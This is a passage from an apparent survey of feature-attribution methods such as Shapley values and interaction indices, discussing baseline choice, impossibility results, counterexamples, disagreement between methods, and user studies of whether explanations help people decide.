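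The analyst can average over many baselines instead of picking one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) prefers averages over data to a fixed baseline, whose choice it calls problematic. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), averaging over the four baselines (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives an interaction of ¼. But the analyst still has to choose which population to average over. If each feature is instead independently 1 in 90% of cases, the average interaction is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Similarly, a lender could compare an applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones. Averaging over baselines is the same as marginal replacement, so it has the same problem with unrealistic inputs.

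Learned replacements address that problem. Frye and colleagues offer two versions. One trains a model to generate plausible values for the missing features, and the other trains a model to predict the value function directly. The explanation then depends on a second trained model, whose errors may look like interactions in the model being explained. Sarpong and Commey note that nobody has settled how to validate such a second model.

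Realistic replacements can also fail to remove information. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. If a generative model fills in a masked background, it generates more snow, so the evidence stays. If it fills in the masked dog, it generates snow there too, which adds evidence. They instead search for an image that brings the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, and use that image as the baseline. This baseline balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the standard baselines did. But the search may not find the best image, and every network needs its own baseline, which makes networks harder to compare.

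Causal knowledge could give an analyst better grounds for deciding some cases. If a steady income leads to savings but savings do not lead to an income, the analyst could let savings change when income changes and not the other way round. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls this approach an interesting alternative to marginal and conditional averages. But someone has to judge what causes what in the world, and no analysis of the model can supply that judgement. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes causal values as less practical than marginal or conditional ones.

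The most modest proposal is to report the choices. Sarpong and Commey suggest a checklist of ten items:

1. the model and the output to explain
2. what counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed
3. the baseline or reference data
4. the value function or masking distribution
5. the path or sampling method
6. which axioms hold and which don't
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
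8. the result of a sanity check, such as randomizing the model's weights
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the case

The proposed list is not an agreed standard, but it would let others repeat a calculation and notice when two studies had explained different things. It covers scores for single features, so a study of interactions would also have to state the interaction index and the maximum order. Item 9 needs its own baseline, for the reasons Picard and colleagues give.

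Disclosure also doesn't prevent an analyst from trying ten baselines and reporting the most convenient result. Fixing the choices before computing scores would prevent that, and showing the results for several reasonable baselines would let readers see which conclusions depend on the choice. In the product example, the interaction is 1 when the baseline sets both features to 0, and 0 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1. A reader who saw all four results would know that the interaction depends on both features being absent from the baseline.

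## What the scores can and cannot show about a model

Once an analyst has fixed the baseline, the value function and the other choices, the scores are fully determined. People use them to answer practical questions, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant or whether a diagnostic model relies on a watermark in the X-ray. Even when computed exactly, the scores provide no information about some of these questions.

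### One score for opposite behaviour

Suppose a lender scores applicants by income alone. The baseline applicant earns $20,000 and scores 0, and our applicant earns $40,000 and scores 30. Two very different models fit these facts:

- Model A adds 1.5 points for every extra $1,000.
- Model B adds 2 points per $1,000 up to $36,000, then subtracts half a point per $1,000.

Income is the only feature, so by efficiency its score must be 30 under both models. But a small raise would help our applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

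*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers every method that is efficient and *linear*, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

In their setting, a user has two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves within a small range, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and picks a hypothesis. We can measure any rule for picking by two rates: how often it recognises the first behaviour, and how often it recognises the second. A coin toss gets half of each right, so its rates add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total. The proof builds a pair of models like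 A and B:

1. Choose a behaviour near the applicant's value, such as rising, and any target score.
2. Build a model that uses only this feature and follows the chosen behaviour near the applicant's value. Farther away, bend the curve until the average baseline output lies below the applicant's output by exactly the target score.
3. The other features do nothing, so linearity and efficiency force this feature's score to equal the target.
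4. Repeat this for the opposite behaviour with the same target. The two models now have the same score, so no rule can tell them apart.

The theorem applies only if the model class is rich enough to contain such bent curves, which ReLU networks can represent easily. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose attributions reveal their slopes, or to the yes/no loan rule, where no values lie between present and absent.

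The methods in the theorem have the properties claimed for them, but these properties don't answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result differently, as showing that no method can have all of a small set of desirable properties.

Interactions can't distinguish models A and B either. Each model has only one feature, so neither has any interactions, and their Möbius coefficients are identical. Masking compares an income of $40,000 with one of $20,000, but the applicant wants to know about $41,000.

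### How often this happens in practice

A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, but trained networks might rarely behave like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the score and the slope have opposite signs, using the curves axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. They report a range of 25% to 50%. That range is right if the baseline values average zero, but other baselines can give much lower rates. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ in only 2% of cases.

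Their experiments used ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether raising or lowering the feature increases the output more, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions from the scores alone.

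SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On some tabular datasets, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did much better: the plain derivative, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the input. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

The image tests were particularly hard for SHAP, because the questions were about single pixels and the software masks whole blocks of them. Both questions were also about small changes, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it. The experiments are good evidence against using these scores to advise on small changes, but they don't test how well the scores describe a move to the baseline.

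### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. We can test whether a raise would help our applicant by running each model with an income of $41,000. Model A returns 31.5 and model B returns 29.5.

Checking that a feature has no effect takes more runs. Suppose we know that the output never changes by more than one point per point of change in the feature. We want to detect any feature that can shift the output by at least one point when we raise the feature by up to five points. The output can't jump, so it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Each randomly chosen value therefore has at least a one-in-five chance of revealing the effect, and 11 runs have at least a 91% chance. If the feature has no effect, the output won't change in any run, so there can't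 be a false alarm.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially when several features may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark, with a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output. The method also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, which is often hard to establish for a real network.

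### Irrelevant features with high scores

Another criticism comes from comparing scores with sufficient explanations, which are sets of features that guarantee a decision. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if we drop any member. One might expect irrelevant features to score zero, or at least lower than relevant ones.

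*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) constructs functions for which this fails. We can read one as an alarm system with three sensors and a monitor. The alarm sounds if the monitor is on and exactly one sensor has failed. Suppose the monitor is on and all three sensors work, so the alarm is silent. With all three sensors working, it would be silent even if the monitor were off, so the monitor is irrelevant. Yet if v(S) is an average taken with all 16 states equally likely, the monitor has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each sensor.

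A feature that affects the prediction can also score 0. Suppose a lender checks the tax returns of self-employed applicants and the payslips of everyone else. A self-employed applicant with both documents in order is approved. The Shapley values are 0.375 for the tax returns, 0.125 for the payslips and 0 for being self-employed, although self-employment determines which document counts. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a case in which two features guarantee the prediction and both score 0, while two irrelevant features score −0.04 and −0.21.

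Misreading a score of zero can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival comparison.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that a relevant feature can score zero in functions with arbitrarily many features, but not that such functions are common. For five yes/no features, their formula guarantees at least 14 such functions out of about 4.3 billion. They call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be far higher.

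### Whether the scores are wrong

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI: Additional Evidence* (2023), a follow-up report by the critics, rejects the natural reply that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. It argues that a score of zero for a crucially important feature would mislead people however the scores are interpreted. It also quotes earlier work that had promised equal scores for features with an identical influence on the prediction.

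The positive score in the alarm example still has a sensible interpretation. If we know nothing about the system, the chance of an alarm is 3/16. Learning that the monitor is on doubles it to 3/8, and the score reflects such increases. The score correctly describes average outputs, but it is misleading when read as showing whether the feature could change the decision, as many people would read it.

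Some of the counterexamples also depend on an odd choice of output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives one in which the classes are labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7, and v(S) is the average label. Feature 1 alone guarantees class 1 but scores 0, while an irrelevant feature scores −0.5. Averaging labels makes little sense if they are only names. If we explain the probability of class 1 instead, feature 1 receives the entire attribution and the other features score 0.

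The critics have since concluded that the problem is the value function and that Shapley values themselves are worth keeping. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. They proved that a feature's Shapley value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the alarm example, each sensor gets ⅓ and the monitor gets 0. In the lending example, the tax returns get ⅔, and the payslips and self-employment get ⅙ each.

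The repaired scores are NP-hard to compute (no known method is fast in every case), even for the restricted circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. They are also never negative, and for numerical outputs the analyst has to decide how large a change counts. The guarantee is strict, so if a feature could change the decision in just one of a million possible cases, a set without it may no longer be sufficient.

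A version that takes less computation explains the probability that the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with 112 possible cases, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the new version never did. The trees came from the critics' collection of counterexamples, so 43 out of 112 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary models. For yes/no outputs, the new version can change only the signs of the scores, so the monitor in the alarm example would still rank first.

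Researchers outside this group have suggested other fixes. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) is mainly about how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, but it proposes a family of related measures that could also replace SHAP scores.

### Whether interactions repair the counterexamples

Many of these failures occur because effects cancel when a method adds them into one score per feature. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, give an extreme case with three features. The output v(S) is 1 when S is {1} or {2, 3} and 0 for every other set, but all three Shapley values are zero. They also prove that the Shapley values can't all be zero if adding features never lowers the output, unless the output is always zero.

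Möbius coefficients separate the effects. The table compares them with the Shapley values for five cases. The fourth is a regression example from Létoffé and colleagues' 2024 paper. Its output is 1 whenever feature 1 is present. When feature 1 is absent, the output is 1.5 if feature 2 is present and −0.5 if it is absent.

| Case | Shapley values | What they hide | Möbius coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
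| Income under models A and B | 30 under both | a raise helps under A and hurts under B | identical for A and B |
| Self-employed applicant | payslips ⅛, tax returns ⅜, self-employment 0 | self-employment decides which document counts | self-employment has −¼ with payslips and +¼ with tax returns |
| v = 1 only for {1} and {2, 3} | all 0 | there are effects at all | 1 for {1} and {2, 3}, −1 for {1, 2} and {1, 3} |
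| Regression example | feature 1: 0, feature 2: ¼ | feature 1 alone fixes the output | ¼ for feature 1, ½ for feature 2, −½ for the pair |
| Alarm | monitor 0.17, each sensor −0.12 | the monitor is irrelevant | 3/16 for the monitor alone |

Reporting interactions fixes the second and third cases completely. For the self-employed applicant, it also gives the right reason, which is that self-employment makes the payslips count for less and the tax returns for more. In the regression example, the coefficients show that feature 1 has an effect, but feature 2 still looks more important. In the alarm example, the monitor's own coefficient is as large as any other.

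The complete list of coefficients contains the answer for the alarm. Adding the coefficients for all subsets of the three sensors gives an average output of v = 0. Since the output is always 0 or 1, the sensors guarantee that the alarm stays silent. But a reader would have to know which coefficients to add, and would need coefficients up to order three. Stopping at pairs gives 3/16, which wrongly suggests that an alarm is still possible. A user who wants a guarantee should therefore compute a sufficient explanation rather than try to infer one from the largest interactions.

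### Tests against known answers

Researchers can also test an explanation on a model whose behaviour they know, but what counts as the right answer differs from test to test.

The sanity checks described at the start, which randomize a network's weights, can expose an explanation that ignores what the network has learned. But passing them proves little, because even a method that scrambled the weights and displayed the result as a heat map would pass.

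A developer can instead build a known answer into the model, for example by training an image model to return a certain class whenever a small mark appears in a corner. A good explanation should then highlight the mark. This test works well with one mark. If an image contains two marks and either is enough to trigger the class, they act like fever and cough under the OR rule. Removing one at a time gives both a score of zero, the Shapley value splits the credit between them, and Möbius coefficients give each full credit and the pair a negative interaction. All three methods describe the model correctly, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether the explanation should show everything that can trigger the class or only what the current prediction depends on.

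Tests on artificial data with known interactions have a different weakness, because the trained model may not have learned the rule that generated the data. A correct explanation of the model's mistake would then fail the test. The tests of Integrated Hessians reduced this risk by using a network whose predictions almost perfectly matched the true outcomes. The 2026 tests of ProxySHAP avoided it wherever they compared estimates with exact scores for the same model. But those comparisons only measure errors in calculating an index, so the exact Shapley values in the alarm example would have an error of zero.

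In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues come closest to testing what a user needs. They took the right answers from the trained network itself and asked a question whose answer someone might act on.

### Why methods disagree

Different attribution methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently, which Krishna and co-authors called the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and co-authors compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

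A low correlation between two methods' scores doesn't show why they differ. Some of the difference is estimation error, which an analyst can measure by repeating one method with new random masks. If LIME's scores vary as much between runs as they differ from SHAP's, the low correlation is weak evidence of a real difference between the methods.

Other disagreements remain even when every calculation is exact. In the alarm example, the ordinary Shapley value ranks the monitor first and the value based on guarantees ranks it last. More model runs would not make the rankings agree, because the first concerns average outputs and the second concerns what could change the decision. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct, which is true until someone states a specific question. Whether a $1,000 raise would help the applicant, for example, has a right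 answer, and a method can get it wrong.

Disagreement can also come from retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, and a computer has checked the proof. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up. For example, if income and savings carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on savings. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and savings first for the other, so it is not stable. If the ranking stays the same for both models, it must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied, which makes it incomplete.

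How strongly a model favours one of two such features depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between their attributions, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature would get about five times the attribution of the other, although the paper's experiments showed that the formula needs a correction. LASSO can drop one feature entirely, which makes the ratio infinite. In random forests the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

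Because of these reversals, an analyst who explains one model can't conclude that income matters more than savings for predicting default in general, even though the explanation of each model may be correct. Averaging scores over many retrained models makes the ranking more stable, but the averaged ranking describes the whole set of models instead of the one that made the decision.

### What a high R² leaves open

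An explanation with an R² of 1 reproduces every masked output exactly. The explanation "30 points for income" does this for both model A and model B, since there are only two masked inputs. It is therefore perfectly faithful to both, even though the models imply opposite advice about a raise. R² measures the fit only on the inputs tested, and masking usually tests each feature only at its actual and baseline values.

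Even on those inputs, R² can be high when the error on the case we want to explain is large. Suppose ten features add 10 points each, and the model adds another 100 points when all ten are present. The unmasked input scores 200, but an explanation that lists 10 points per feature and no interactions predicts only 100. Because this explanation is exact on the 1,023 masked inputs, its R² over all 1,024 inputs is 0.96. Efficient methods avoid this error. For other methods, the analyst should report the error on the unmasked input separately.

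An explanation of one case may also fail for the next. The coefficients for one applicant describe the model's outputs on inputs that mix that applicant's values with baseline values. An applicant with a different income and repayment record has a different table of masked outputs, in which other interactions may dominate. Before claiming that a pattern holds across applicants, an analyst has to test it on applicants not used to find it.

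A high R² is not evidence about causes in the world, because R² only measures how closely an explanation matches the model. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks partly from whether patients take blood-pressure tablets, which doctors prescribe to people at higher risk. Masking the tablets lowers the predicted risk by 10 points, and an explanation with an R² of 1 gives them a score of 10. That score correctly describes how the model's output depends on the entry for tablets, but if a patient stopped taking them, the real risk would probably rise even though the predicted risk would fall.

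Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. To find out what the tablets do, researchers need evidence about patients, such as a clinical trial.

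## Whether the explanations help people decide

Banks and hospitals give staff explanations of models in the hope that the staff will make better decisions. An explanation can describe a model correctly without improving decisions, so researchers have to test it on people.

### An audit of eight Shapley formulations

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, had 37 people judge whether cases such as card payments and loan applications were risks, for a total of 3,735 reviews. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

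Reviewers saw the model's risk score and the data for each case. Except in a comparison condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The chart's format stayed the same, but the values came from one of eight formulations, which differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. Reviewers also rated their confidence in each decision and the clarity of the explanation.

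The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Substitute for an absent feature | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
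| Values from other cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| The same, drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values altered to change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and no formulation reliably shortened the slowest reviews. However, reviewers found the explanations clearest when missing values were filled in separately for each feature, and most confusing when they were filled in with zeros. Three formulations clearly raised reviewers' confidence, and the conditional one raised it most.

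Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of *automation bias*, relying on a machine's output without checking it enough. Explanations that make staff more confident but no more accurate may lead them to approve the model's mistakes with more conviction. In the audit, people were much more likely to decide wrongly when the model's score was far off.

The risk is plausible, but the audit measures it only indirectly, through the gap between confidence and accuracy. Comparing how often people followed a wrong score with and without an explanation would measure it more directly. The estimates of accuracy are also imprecise. For the formulation with the best accuracy, the standard error is consistent with odds ratios from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 76% to 87%. The audit found no benefit,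 but its results don't rule out a modest one.

The usual mathematical tests poorly predicted what reviewers found clear. Using zeros gave the best result on the Deletion test, but reviewers found it the most confusing. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were also associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume they are easier to use.

In an earlier experiment, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) found that attributions helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions (*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*).

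### Three ways to rank three saliency maps

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared LIME, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses derivatives at a network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions of an image. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, they looked at three photographs with their maps, estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind of object, and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

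| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and satisfaction | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on seven mathematical metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM was best for the users' tasks, Guided Backpropagation was best on the metrics, and no method was best on the questionnaires. Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and for single photographs its lead over Guided Backpropagation was not significant. Since every group saw maps, the study can't show whether any of the maps was better than no map.

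It is surprising that Guided Backpropagation scored best on these metrics, because Adebayo and colleagues found in the sanity checks described at the start that its maps were insensitive to the weights in a network's higher layers. A method can evidently score well on several standard metrics while ignoring much of what a network has learned.

Some metrics gave better scores to less helpful explanations. With both Grad-CAM and LIME, people estimated accuracy better from maps that changed more when the image changed slightly, although researchers usually count such instability as a fault.

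It is also unclear how much users gain from a more faithful explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people, using artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. Participants saw curves with a highlighted region and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign each curve to. The highlighted region overlapped with the region that determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback before predicting another 20 without it.

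People did worse with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to the person reading the explanation.

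### What researchers and practitioners check

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common approach, and the 24 respondents (71%) who used it named 16 different techniques. Fifteen of the 34 (44%) said they had not known how to check the quality of their explanations.

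Eight respondents (23.5%) had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct. Five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, which is the same mistake as trusting a saliency map because it highlights the bird in an image. More respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement (18) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported it (10).

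Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia. Even if they had been chosen at random, a result of 44.1% from so few people would be compatible with a true figure from about 27% to 61%. The survey shows that these problems occur, but not how common they are in industry.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Although 77% proposed a new method, only 11% formally defined explanation or interpretability. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% tested faithfulness. The language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, so the 11% figures are rough, but the gap between 11% and 77% is too wide to result from such errors. The count excludes conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

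### How people read interactions

The user studies above showed people scores or highlights for single features. Interactions might help more, or they might be too hard to read. In 2021, Tsang and colleagues called for user studies of interactions, but there are still few, and most are small.

The best-known evidence on the limits of human readers is a psychology paper, *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Graeme Halford and three colleagues gave 30 academics bar charts of interactions and incomplete written descriptions to fill in. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and at five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment about the four-way interactions: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

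An explanation may still be able to include an interaction of order five, because it can state the interaction in words, whereas Halford's participants had to work it out by comparing bars. "You get these 30 points only if you meet all five conditions" is easy to understand. But an applicant who reads several overlapping interactions, some positive and some negative, has to combine them, which may be closer to Halford's task.

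Results vary even for interactions between two features. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, trained an additive model to predict deaths in intensive care and showed 12 doctors four plots of single features and four heat maps of pairs. The doctors correctly judged 83% of yes/no statements about the plots, with no large difference between single features and pairs. In *EUCA* (2021), however, only a few participants could correctly read a heat map of two features. The doctors had watched a ten-minute training video and could point at any part of a plot to read its value, which may have helped.

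The doctors understood the plots but agreed barely more than chance would predict on which ones to keep in the model (0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Some accepted most of the plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the plots that matched their medical knowledge.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that shows higher-order interactions by adding one feature at a time. It might first show bike rentals by hour, then only at weekends, then only at weekends in winter. Five machine-learning experts tried it and rated it highly. All five struggled with the display that separates a feature's interactions from its own effect, though three eventually felt they understood it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool improved anyone's decisions. They all kept changing feature values to see what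 the model would predict, which is the most direct way to answer many practical questions.

An older study, *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018), did measure performance. It presented ACD, which explains a prediction by building up from small groups of features to larger ones. For example, ACD might show "very good" as positive and "not very good" as negative. Participants had to pick the more accurate of two networks, one of which had some of its weights scrambled. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) reports that, on ordinary photographs, people did better than guessing with only one of the four methods, ACD. This is good evidence that groups of features can help, but ACD shows the contribution of a whole phrase, not the interaction within it.

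In a later experiment, reported in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), people ranked similar displays by how much they would trust the model. Given the audit's results for confidence, these rankings are weak evidence that the displays improve decisions.

So far, showing interactions has most clearly helped readers that are language models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted rules in a small decision model. Some rules required two trigger words together, and others required any one of several. Four language models then had to predict the small model's decisions in 55 cases. When given only single-word scores, they confused the two kinds of rule. Adding the sign of each pair's interaction raised one model's correct predictions from 44 to 54 and another's from 41 to 53. A third improved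 only slightly, and the fourth not at all. The same experiment would be easy to run with people and is worth doing.

No published study appears to have varied how many interactions people see, so nobody knows how many they can use. Hegselmann and colleagues reduced 561 possible heat maps to 34 for the final model, partly so that doctors could review it in a reasonable time. SPEX's explanations of long film reviews averaged 82 terms, and there is no evidence that readers can use that many.

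### Finding faults and making discoveries

Many people use explanations for debugging or science rather than everyday decisions. A developer may waste an afternoon on a misleading explanation, but can test it before acting on it. On this view, a method succeeds if it helps people find things they would otherwise have missed, even if most users find its output confusing.

The survey gives this view some support. Eighteen of the 34 respondents used explanations to debug or improve models, and 26 said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately with their goals. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. They also do not apply their criticism to research on the insides of models when its main aim is scientific understanding.

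Individual cases are more convincing when someone has checked the finding by other means. Outside data confirmed the drug interaction that Integrated Hessians found, and an accuracy test supported what BiLRP's maps suggested about lost facial detail. Singh and colleagues found that an image classifier relied partly on a hockey player's skates to recognise a puck, but they did not correct the classifier.

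After studying the plots of their intensive-care model, Hegselmann and colleagues removed 157 implausible measurements from the data. This made the plots easier to read but hardly affected the model's accuracy.

A model of the same type, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* applied to pneumonia, had a more serious fault. Hegselmann and colleagues recount that it rated patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die, which contradicts medical evidence. A likely reason is that hospitals treated these patients more intensively. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered them. Because the model is a sum of separate effects, its developers can correct the effect for asthma without retraining the rest.

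These findings involved single features, pairs or whole regions of an image. The nearest example for high-order interactions is SPEX's explanation of GPT-4o mini's mistake on a trolley problem, which is still unconfirmed. Readers also can't tell from published successes how many other leads failed. Even when an explanation is accurate, someone has to recognise that it shows a fault. The asthma effect was really in the model, but people needed medical knowledge to see that it was dangerous.
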